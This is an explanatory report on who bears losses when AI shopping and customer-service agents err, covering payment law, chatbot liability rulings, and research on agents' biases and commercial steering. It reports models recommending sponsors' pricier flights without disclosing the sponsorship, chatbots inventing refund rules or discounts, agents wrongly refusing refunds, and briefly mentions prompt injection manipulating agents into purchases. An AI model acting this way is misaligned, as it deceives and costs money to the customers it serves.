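Visa (2026) announced in July that agents had completed live purchases for cardholders in Europe, and TinyFish lists the travel company lastminute.com among the merchants. Suppose a British customer sets a limit of £400 and the agent buys a ticket for £640.

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it. Neither has an express exception like Regulation E's for people who lend someone an access device. The customer could therefore argue that they consented to payments of up to £400 but not to this one. The bank would reply that customers give consent in whatever way its terms require, and that the agent used the agreed method. The bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment, and a record of the card's use isn't necessarily enough to prove that the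 customer authorized it.

In the UK and EU, the bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. If the means of payment was lost, stolen or misused, the customer may have to cover up to £35 of the loss in the UK or €50 in the EU. But a customer who was grossly negligent with their security details can lose the full amount. Regulation E, the US rule, has no exception for gross negligence. If both payments counted as unauthorized, a British customer who gave an agent their banking password against the bank's terms could therefore be worse off in this respect than an American.

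Another British and European rule may suit the flight better. Customers have eight weeks to ask for a refund of a payment they did authorize if it went through the seller, they hadn't agreed to an exact amount, and the total was more than they could reasonably have expected. Someone who set a limit of £400 could hardly have expected to pay £640. But the bank might argue that the agent had agreed to an exact price at the checkout, so the claim would depend on whether the agent's agreement counted as the customer's.

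Security rules could prevent many of these disputes. British and European banks must use strong customer authentication for most online payments. This usually combines two proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The approval must be linked to a particular amount and seller, so a customer who has to approve £640 has a chance to notice the amount. But an agent with standing permission can't supply its user's fingerprint while the user is asleep, and Suresh warns that the European rules can stop an agent's purchase entirely.

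Other consumer rights don't help much with this ticket. For purchases costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, British law makes a credit card company share the seller's liability if the seller breaks the contract or misleads the buyer, but the airline did neither. The 14-day right to cancel many online purchases doesn't cover airline tickets.

### Where the loss should fall

US law now leaves most of the loss from the $640 ticket with the customer. This encourages customers to set low limits and read their statements. But they can't improve the model or see how often it exceeds a price limit, so making them pay does little to reduce its errors.

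If banks had to refund agents' mistakes, customers would get their money back quickly from a company they already know how to contact. Banks would also have a reason to detect unusual purchases and refuse error-prone agents. But a bank that sees only an airline's name and $640 can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or the customer changed their mind. It might block agents altogether, which Goodwin points out would limit its exposure. Some participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium suggested that banks shouldn't be liable when they didn't know an agent was involved. That argument is fair when an agent exceeds its budget, but weaker when a criminal has manipulated the agent, because banks already refund many thefts they couldn't have foreseen.

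Chargebacks move the loss to merchants. They give an airline a reason to show its full price and refund terms clearly, and perhaps to offer a longer cancellation period for bookings made by agents. But the airline in this example did nothing wrong and couldn't have known about the $400 limit. Customers who simply regretted a purchase could also blame their agents. Merchants with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose the ability to take cards, so some would refuse agents' orders. Goodwin expects large merchants to pass the risk on to agent providers by contract, while small shops often won't have the bargaining power to do this.

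Agent providers have the best chance of preventing mistakes, because they know the customer's instruction and see the order before it goes through. Suppose a provider's agent books a million flights a year, and one booking in 200 exceeds the customer's limit by $240. Customers lose $1.2 million a year. A price check costing $300,000 a year that halved the errors would be worth buying, because it would save customers $600,000. But a provider that doesn't bear the losses may not buy it, except to protect its reputation. Individual customers have little reason to demand it either, because the average loss is only $1.20 per booking.

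Making providers pay would also have drawbacks. They might raise subscription prices or ask for approval so often that the agent became a nuisance. A small provider might not have the money to cover a fault that affected thousands of users on the same day, so it would need insurance. Some customers would claim to have given instructions they never gave, so the provider would have to keep a record of instructions that the customer could also see.

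Private network rules, the Consumer Bankers Association's preferred solution, could assign these losses without waiting for Congress, at least for agents that pay by card. Visa already requires providers to register and to enforce users' limits. It could also require them to refund customers when an agent exceeds those limits. In the flight example, the provider would owe $240 if the customer could use the ticket and $640 if they couldn't. For a purchase caused by prompt injection, the card issuer could refund the customer first, then recover the money from the provider if the provider's security had been poor. The customer wouldn't have to prove how the attack worked.

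Mistakes that break no stated limit, such as the one-hour connection through customs in Goodwin's example, would still be difficult. Goodwin's lawyers suggest that the traveller could argue for an unstated condition that the ticket be usable in practice. If providers had to pay whenever almost any traveller would have rejected the booking, they would have a reason to teach their agents about connection times. If they also had to pay because a traveller disliked 6 a.m. departures but hadn't said so, their safest response would be to have agents ask about everything.

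## When a company's own agent makes the mistake

Suppose an airline's own agent cancels the wrong passenger's booking. The airline chose the agent, decided which bookings it could change, and saves on staff by using it. The passenger didn't write the agent's instructions and may have thought it was a person. Customers' own agents raise the difficult question of whether the customer authorized what the agent did. That question hardly arises here because the airline gave the agent its power. Courts and regulators have mostly held companies responsible for their own agents, although nearly all the decisions so far concern false statements, not actions on accounts.

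### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's bereavement page, which gave the opposite rule. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within a week of asking. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused a refund.

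In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

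The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that it had carelessly given wrong information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada replied that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by clicking a link. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, or should trust the bereavement page more than the chatbot.

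The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The award appears to be C$20 too low. By the decision's own figures, Rivers made the total Moffatt paid C$10 too small and the bereavement fare for the outbound flight C$10 too large.)

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms without producing them. A company that produced clear terms, or evidence of careful testing, might have a stronger defence. The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements, meaning liable however careful they were. *Moffatt* doesn't go that far, because Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care.

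### When the agent cancels, refuses or charges

Moffatt had to prove reliance because the chatbot had only given information. A passenger whose booking the airline's agent cancels by mistake usually has a simpler claim. The airline has broken its contract with them, so it generally doesn't matter how carefully it tested its software. If the ticket cost $300 and the cheapest replacement costs $500, the passenger can usually claim the $200 difference on top of a refund, unless the contract or the rules for air travel limit it.

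When an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer is still legally entitled to the money but may believe the agent and give up. Suppose a shop's agent wrongly refuses 2,000 refunds a year for broken $45 kettles, and one customer in ten persists until the shop pays. The shop pays out $9,000 and keeps $81,000 that it owes. Few people would sue over $45, so individual claims give the shop little reason to fix the agent.

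Customers can challenge a refusal more easily if they can reach an employee. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to put customers through to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Reaching an employee will help only if that employee can overrule the agent.

If a company's agent adds an upgrade the customer never agreed to, the customer can demand a refund from the company and may also be able to dispute the charge with their bank or card issuer. They are in a stronger position than someone whose own shopping agent overspent, because they gave nobody permission to buy the upgrade.

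### What the UK regulator expects

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has told businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it (*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 9 March 2026). A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might also have to compensate customers. For a shop that keeps $81,000 in unpaid refunds, this liability is a much bigger threat than a few small claims.

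The CMA wants businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. Before launch, a business should test whether the agent respects customers' legal and contractual rights and obtains any consent the law requires. After launch, people should regularly check the agent's work, and the business should fix problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with many customers or vulnerable ones.

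For an agent that handles refunds, the CMA distinguishes between customers with faulty goods and customers who have changed their minds, because different rules apply. The agent also has to follow any more generous promise in the shop's own terms, such as a longer return period. Someone with suitable experience should review the agent's conversations and check that it applied the right time limit and refund amount.

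The guidance doesn't specify how many conversations to review, but a small random sample can easily miss a problem. If an agent gets one refund request in 100 wrong, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has only about a 39% chance of seeing a mistake. If the agent refuses a tenth of all requests and every mistake is a wrongful refusal, then one refusal in ten is wrong, and a reviewer who reads 50 refusals is almost certain to find at least one mistake.

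Comparing an agent to an employee works well for deciding who is responsible, but an agent's mistake can affect many more customers than one employee's, because every customer deals with the same agent.

### Rulings and complaints since Moffatt

On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled against Aesthetify, a company that sells beauty treatments. Its chatbot, which could also book appointments, had called the company's two managing directors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They are doctors but have no specialist qualification. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that the supplier had trained it only on the company's own accurate material.

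The court treated the chatbot's answers as Aesthetify's own conduct. According to the German law firm Härting, the decisive point was that Aesthetify could control how the chatbot responded. After the complaint, the company had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The court also rejected the argument that customers know chatbots make mistakes, reasoning that Aesthetify would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if customers distrusted it.

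The court banned the false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for violations, but it didn't have to decide whether any patient deserved compensation. The judgment wasn't final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) report that another German court held Google liable in June for its AI search summaries. They welcome the ruling as the kind of accountability the public needs.

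A Chinese ruling went the other way, but it concerned a general chatbot rather than a company's own agent. In June 2025 a user asked the chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When the user objected, it promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued, for nearly 10,000 yuan according to Sixth Tone, and lost in January 2026. According to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, the court didn't regard the chatbot's promise as a statement of its provider's intentions. Neither side appealed. A shop's agent is different because the shop uses it to tell customers about the shop's own prices and refunds.

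Complaints are much more common than rulings. The China Consumers Association handled 985,928 complaints of all kinds in the first half of 2026. According to CCPIT's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026), customers often complained that AI agents gave unreliable information or made it hard to reach a person. *AI客服承诺不实怎么办* ("What to do when AI customer service makes false promises"; 齐, 2026) describes a complaint from a buyer who alleged that a used-car app's agent had told him the price of 28,700 yuan included transfer fees. He said that after he paid a deposit of 2,000 yuan, a salesperson asked for another 1,000 yuan for the transfer. He wanted his deposit back. No court has ruled on his claims.

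Some companies correct such mistakes without a dispute. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, a support bot called Sam invented a rule for users of the coding tool Cursor. The company's co-founder, Michael Truell, publicly confirmed that the rule didn't exist and that customers could use Cursor on several machines, but the false rule had already spread on Reddit and Hacker News.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published judgment about an AI service agent that wrongly cancelled a booking or charged a customer. As of mid-June, DLA Piper had found no American decision even on a company's liability for false commercial claims made by its chatbot. The closest example of enforcement over a system's actions, rather than its statements, is the 2022 Wells Fargo order, which concerned older software that froze customers' accounts. The lack of judgments doesn't show that such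 mistakes are rare, since businesses can settle small disputes privately and many customers never pursue them.

### Passing the cost to a supplier

A business that has compensated a customer may try to recover the money from the agent's supplier. How much it recovers depends mainly on their contract. Suppose a faulty update makes a shop's agent send $45 refunds to 2,000 people who aren't entitled to them, and the shop can't get the $90,000 back from them. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of $60,000, the shop bears at least $30,000 of the loss. It could bear all of it if the supplier shows that the agent correctly followed an outdated refund policy the shop had given it. The shop therefore needs a record of each change, including who made it and when.

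None of this should delay the customer's refund. As the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz writes in CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), such contracts "do not bind consumers or regulators". Sometimes the injured person can also sue the supplier directly. An American court has let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens candidates, on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers. The court did not find Workday liable in that decision.

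In California, neither company can argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars that defence for any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI system. DLA Piper notes that a defendant can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, or how much of the fault was the defendant's.

Insurance can cover some of the remaining losses. In May 2025 Lloyd's of London began offering policies through a start-up called Armilla. According to PYMNTS, they cover court claims against a business by customers or others harmed by an underperforming AI product. Such a policy might pay nothing to a business that issued 2,000 mistaken refunds, because nobody has sued it.

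In the EU, product liability law gives some injured people a claim even if nobody was careless. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older summaries still give 9 December, which the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected. According to Liang, Chinese courts have instead classed generative AI as a service, so a claimant there has to show fault.

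The directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

| Damage | Does the directive cover it? | Example involving a company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm | Yes | The agent changes a medicine order to a dangerous dose |
| Damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work | Yes | The agent turns off a customer's heating, and a frozen pipe floods the house |
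| Loss or corruption of data not used for work | Yes | The agent closes the wrong storage account and erases family photos |
| Purely financial loss | No | The agent cancels a €600 flight or refuses a refund |

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) also rules out claims based on privacy breaches or discrimination alone. Customers may have other claims for these losses, but the directive won't help with most mistakes with orders, bookings and refunds.

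Where the directive does apply, the customer still has to prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if proving one would be excessively difficult and the customer shows that a defect is likely. If the business and its supplier are both liable, the customer can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can pursue the other. A shop that puts its own name on a supplier's agent might count as the manufacturer. Neither company can use its terms to limit what it owes the injured person under the directive.

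### When the agent is too generous

In February 2026 an anonymous shop owner wrote on a British legal-advice forum on Reddit that the shop's AI chat assistant had invented an 80% discount and that a customer had then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The story appears to be unverified, and no court has ruled on it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article that cites the post, argues that a business should stand behind what its chatbot says.

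Contract law doesn't usually let customers take advantage of a mistake they have noticed. Li Peiran, a judge's assistant at a Beijing court, sets out a test in the *Beijing Daily* (北京日报) article *电商智能客服的承诺算不算数？* (2026) ("Do the promises of online shops' AI agents count?"). A clear promise from the shop's own agent, such as a full refund for goods damaged in transit, can become part of the contract, but a vague offer to "try to coordinate" can't. The product page, the order terms and later messages also matter, and the shop needn't bear the whole cost of an obvious error that the customer knew about or should have noticed. Li was explaining Chinese law to shoppers rather than deciding a case. Courts elsewhere also ask what the customer could reasonably believe.

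Judged that way, Air Canada's mistake wasn't obvious. A 90-day period for claiming a bereavement fare sounds like something an airline might offer, and the link to the correct rule didn't change that. An 80% discount is harder to judge. A customer might believe it during a clearance sale, but probably not if the agent had offered 10% a minute earlier and raised the offer each time they asked. If the customer had pretended to be a manager, the shop would have a strong reason to refuse the discount. The Hamm court left open whether a company answers for false statements that a user provokes with loaded questions.

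The shop may also have time to withdraw. Many online shops' terms treat an order as the customer's offer to buy, which the shop accepts only when it confirms the order or sends the goods. A shop that notices the discount before then can often cancel the order and refund the customer. Withdrawing is harder once the customer has acted on the promise, as Moffatt did by flying.

Refunds raise the same issue after the money has gone. If the agent refunds $450 for a $45 kettle, the customer can see the mistake, and the shop can generally ask for the extra $405 back. If it refunds the right price two days after the return period has ended, the customer may reasonably take this as goodwill, and the shop will probably have to accept the loss. Even when the shop is entitled to the $405, it should ask the customer for it rather than let the agent charge their saved card, because the customer hasn't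 agreed to that charge.

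## What companies gain, and whose interests the agent serves

An agent can cost its user money without making a mistake. Suppose an agent provider earns a 5% commission on every sale, and its agent finds suitable running shoes at $90 and at $140. The provider earns $4.50 from the first pair and $7 from the second, so it gains $2.50 if the customer spends an extra $50. A $150 spending limit wouldn't block the more expensive pair, and a customer who saw only that pair might approve it.

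Researchers have shown that many models will steer customers towards a sponsor when a company suggests it. They have found much less evidence that the large agent providers do this.

### Where the money comes from

A $20 monthly subscription earns an agent provider $240 a year, whatever the user buys. To earn the same from a 5% commission, the provider would need the user to spend $4,800 a year through the agent. A provider whose agent is free for most uses, as Muse is, gets no subscription income from most users, so it has more reason to seek money from sellers.

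OpenAI has tried commissions and advertising as well as subscriptions. It planned to take a cut of purchases completed in ChatGPT, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans* (2026). It began testing ads there in January 2026, and *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the ads reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks. In August it extended ads to 31 European markets. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) notes that the ads are most likely to appear when someone asks what to buy.

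An assistant that understands its user better can match ads better, which makes each ad worth more to the provider. But *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) argues that ads can make the assistant less useful, because users may come to distrust it and withhold details it needs.

The details customers share with an agent are valuable too. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite research that found popular assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, sharing consumer data with companies such as Meta and Google for advertising and analytics. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) argues that sellers can also infer how much a buyer would pay from how the agent describes the buyer. For example, if an agent tells a hotel that its user is a surgeon celebrating an anniversary, the hotel can guess that the user would pay more, even if the agent doesn't mention a budget.

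Retailers have the opposite worry. A person who visits a shop's website for coffee filters may see an ad for a coffee machine and buy both, while an agent sent for filters will probably buy only filters. Suppose the shop makes $2 on the filters and $1.50 from sellers who pay to show ads to the shopper. If an agent places the order, the shop could lose the $1.50, almost half its income from that visit. In Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026), Marshal Cohen of the research firm Circana said that retailers want to show customers their other products, and that handing over the customer would leave retailers "in the replenishment mode".

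The main gain from a company's own agent is lower support costs. Klarna's agent handled two-thirds of its chats. If a shop with 100,000 chats a month did the same, and each chat cost $4 with an employee and 50 cents with the agent, it would save about $233,000 a month. But a chat costs just as little when the agent wrongly refuses a request and the customer gives up, so a company that counts only closed chats will record that as a saving too.

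Agents could take payments away from card networks. If accepting cards costs an airline 2%, it pays $12.80 on a $640 ticket. Few travellers think about that fee, but an agent could easily switch to a cheaper payment system in return for a small discount. Visa and Mastercard therefore have a commercial reason to offer agents tokens, identity checks and dispute rules, which also protect customers.

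### Why OpenAI dropped the first Instant Checkout

OpenAI quietly removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Twenty days later, it said publicly that the first version lacked flexibility. Judging by the sales figures, the reason seems simpler: few shops had joined and few people were buying.

OpenAI had promised more than a million Shopify merchants. On 3 March, Shopify's president said that only around a dozen were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Etsy, which had made millions of items available, told Modern Retail that it didn't see a large volume of sales. ChatGPT's recommendations did bring visitors to its site.

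Walmart's conversion rate, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, was a third as high for products sold inside ChatGPT as for those that required a click through to Walmart. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) puts conversion on ChatGPT's buy button at under 1%, against an industry average of 3% to 4%, but people who ask a chatbot about products may be further from a decision than people already in a shop. Walmart's comparison is more informative because it involves one retailer and one chatbot, though the two groups of products weren't the same.

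Walmart's Daniel Danker blamed the single-item checkout. Customers feared that buying products separately would bring them five boxes, and many already had other items in a Walmart basket. An executive at another large retailer wanted live stock levels, coupons, loyalty points and store pick-up, and wanted to collect customer data, which helps the retailer more than the shopper.

EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout* adds that OpenAI never built a system to collect state sales taxes, and takes this as a sign that sales stayed small. But the lack of a tax system could equally have been one reason sales stayed small.

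OpenAI turned to apps that retailers run inside ChatGPT. According to Forrester, most merchants with these apps appear to send shoppers to their own sites to pay. ChatGPT helps the customer find the product, while the retailer keeps the basket and the customer's details. This means the provider earns less from completing sales and has more reason to charge for influence over what people see.

### Shopping with an agent and letting it buy

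Many people now use AI to shop without letting it buy anything. Surveys cited in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025, though "assisted" can mean only that they asked for advice. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* (March 2026) reported that among adults in the US, UK and Canada who regularly use chatbots to find answers, researching products was one of the two most common uses, and completing a purchase in the chatbot was the least common.

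Shops' own figures agree. Instacart said in March that only a very small percentage of its orders began directly with AI agents.

Muse and Dots came out after these surveys, and they make buying easier. But the number of people who have set one up is a poor measure of purchases, because it counts someone whose agent only summarizes email the same as someone whose agent books flights. Far fewer people can let a dot pay than use ChatGPT, because ChatGPT Wallet is open only to some paying subscribers in the United States. The most useful figure for either product would be completed purchases per active user, reported along with returns and disputes.

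### What agents prefer when nobody pays them

An agent can favour a seller even when no one has arranged it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured this by sending customers' agents to a mock shop that displayed eight products. The researchers shuffled the products' positions and added labels at random, so any consistent change in the agents' choices had to come from the position or the label.

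A product's position on the page strongly affected whether the agents chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Neither telling the agents to ignore position nor replacing the web page with a plain text list did much to reduce this effect.

The labels had opposite effects. The table shows what would happen to a product that an agent otherwise chose 10% of the time.

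| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

A seller with the "Overall Pick" label could raise its price by 65% to 138%, depending on the model, without losing sales to these agents. The shop awards that label, so it could influence visiting agents without paying their providers.

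Sellers can also rewrite their product descriptions. In the same study, a second AI model revised one product's description without inventing features. Three-quarters of the revisions made no significant difference, but the most successful raised a phone cover's share of Gemini's choices by 23.6 percentage points. Merchants already write for AI models. When Instant Checkout launched, Fortune (2025) reported that merchants who wanted to appear in it had to supply detailed, structured product data that the model could read.

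In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much more models would pay for a product described with such phrases. They showed models two equally priced products, added a sales phrase to one, then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The effects varied widely, even among six phrases or framings that each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices. A price rise of 1.6% cancelled the effect of the weakest, while the strongest withstood a rise of up to 21.4%. Some of this may be reasonable, since "chosen by over 10,000 customers" is useful information if true. But an agent that can't check the claim will pay the same premium to a seller who made it up.

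Microsoft's experiment added sellers with agents of their own. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent searched, asked questions, received offers and paid for one. The researchers scored each purchase as

benefit = value × fit − price

where value is twice the average price of what the customer wanted, and fit is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. If a meal usually costs $20, an agent that buys a suitable one for $18 earns its user $40 − $18 = $22. If the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating the user asked for, the user loses the whole $18.

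A business's position in the search results had almost no effect on whether the leading models chose it. But the models accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never the third. A restaurant could therefore gain more from answering quickly than from cooking better food or charging less. As the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

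Newer tests suggest that some of these biases shrink when a model reasons for longer. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people did, and a low rank did less to stop them from looking at a product. Position affected their final choice mainly when they were set to low reasoning effort. That setting is cheaper to run, so a provider could save money by using it and make its agent a worse shopper without telling anyone.

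Newer models aren't necessarily neutral, though. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* also found that models had strong position biases, which varied between versions, and that model updates drastically changed which products sold. Microsoft's result on first offers comes from 2025 models, so it may not hold for the agents people use now.

### What happens when a seller pays

Shops and booking sites have long promoted what earns them most, and their agents may do the same. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as a company's agent, in the role of assistant on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions encouraged the model to favour sponsoring airlines but didn't require it. Sponsors' flights cost $1,200 to $1,500, while comparable flights on other airlines cost $500 to $700.

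Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsor's flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poorer. When they promoted a sponsor, they often did not disclose the sponsorship.

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the experiment shows only that models follow instructions. It also notes that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, since some travellers will pay more for a better airline. Both points are fair, and the experiment isn't evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers its users, but it does show that customers can't count on the model to refuse if a company decides to steer them.

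Customers can partly protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. When Maier and colleagues repeated the test, this cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models. They did not test agents that go on to buy. Most of the models were small, and the two from OpenAI were old.

Salvi and colleagues tested the effect on people by having 2,012 readers choose an e-book from a catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4% of readers picked a sponsored title. With a chatbot that only listed those titles first, 26.8% did, which wasn't a significant difference. With a chatbot instructed to persuade, 61.2% did.

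Readers who had been persuaded were about as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking $1, so the steering didn't make them value their choice measurably less. But the book was free, and the result might differ for a flight at twice the price.

An agent can also steer a customer before recommending anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines agents that influence a choice through the questions they ask. An agent paid to sell one laptop could ask about screen size, where that laptop does well, and never mention battery life. The evidence so far comes from a synthetic test without human shoppers.

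An audit cited in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT displays ads below its answer, separate from the text. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public evidence that OpenAI or Meta has told its agent to prefer a product because the seller paid. But the incentives to favor particular sellers are growing. In February, Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, so the largest online shop in the United States now has a stake in a company whose agent is supposed to compare shops.

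Pouryousef and colleagues did find paid content reaching agents by another route. Many agents get information from outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to tools. Of 101,363 such services that anyone could query, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising. Only 9.3% of the ads collected carried a clear "sponsored" label. Most of the ads they could trace came from the service's own operator, typically as links that earn a commission. Even an agent built to disclose paid content could pass on an unlabeled ad without disclosing that it was paid for.

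### Disclosure, loyalty, testing and switching

The UK's CMA published a research report, *Agentic AI and consumers*, on 9 March 2026, alongside its guidance for businesses. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the CMA expects agents to save people time and effort but warns that personalized help could turn into manipulation or lock-in. Under the guidance, a business using an agent to compare prices should disclose how much of the market it covers, how it ranks results and what links it has with suppliers.

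Disclosure may affect agents' choices more than people's. When Salvi and colleagues warned readers about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, which wasn't a significant drop. The agents in the 2025 mock shop chose labelled products less often. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that every ad sent to an agent include a standard field with the advertiser's name, the reason the ad was selected and the link's destination. The app could then show this information to the user regardless of what the model wrote.

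A label doesn't remove the provider's reason to steer purchases, and nobody reads it before the agent buys under standing permission. A duty of loyalty would go further by legally requiring the agent to put its user first. *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard's report for the Open Markets Institute, asks policymakers to ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when they don't. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues for a fiduciary standard. It adds that if models are too complex for companies to guarantee their loyalty, that is a reason not to deploy them.

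That answer is too simple, because an agent with a position bias can pick the wrong shoes without being disloyal. A court would also struggle to tell bias from steering in a single purchase. A narrower rule, barring a customer's agent from earning more from one suitable product than from another, would be easier to enforce. The provider could charge the user or take the same fixed fee from every seller, but it would no longer gain $2.50 from the $140 shoes.

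Such a duty makes less sense for a shop's own agent, which customers expect to sell the shop's goods. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) recommends that a general assistant stay on the buyer's side and that merchants run separate agents that openly sell.

Independent testing could detect steering that no customer would notice. A tester could send an agent the same requests many times and change only which seller pays a commission. The tester would need about 1,600 requests in each group to reliably detect that a commission raises a seller's share of the agent's choices from 50% to 55%. Someone who buys 100 things a year could not gather that much evidence alone.

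The tests have to use the product that customers use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical shopping questions to ChatGPT's public website and to the version OpenAI sells to developers, and on average only 12% of the websites displayed were common to both. Answers also changed when the researchers repeated a question. Such testing has some legal backing in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which subjects it to independent audits. A test of commissions would also need the provider's payment records, since outsiders can't see which sellers pay.

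Published results would give customers a reason to change agents, but customers also need an easy way to switch. A person leaving Muse has to reconnect shops, re-enter sizes and addresses, and rebuild every spending limit. If that takes three hours and steering costs $30 a year, most people will stay. Providers could reduce the work by letting users export their preferences and limits in a common format, though switching won't help if every provider takes the same commissions.

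For a large purchase, a customer can more easily ask a second agent than switch to it. In the same audit, ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5.4% of the websites they displayed, so the second answer will usually draw on different sources.

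## Whether a service may shut out an agent its customer has chosen

Asking a second agent works only if shops let both agents in. Amazon has tried since 2025 to keep out agents it hasn't approved, first by suing Perplexity and then by blocking Meta's Muse. A federal appeals court has refused to treat Perplexity as a hacker for helping customers shop in their own Amazon accounts. But the court didn't give customers a right to use an agent, and Amazon can still forbid agents in its terms or block the ones it recognizes.

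### Amazon's case against Perplexity

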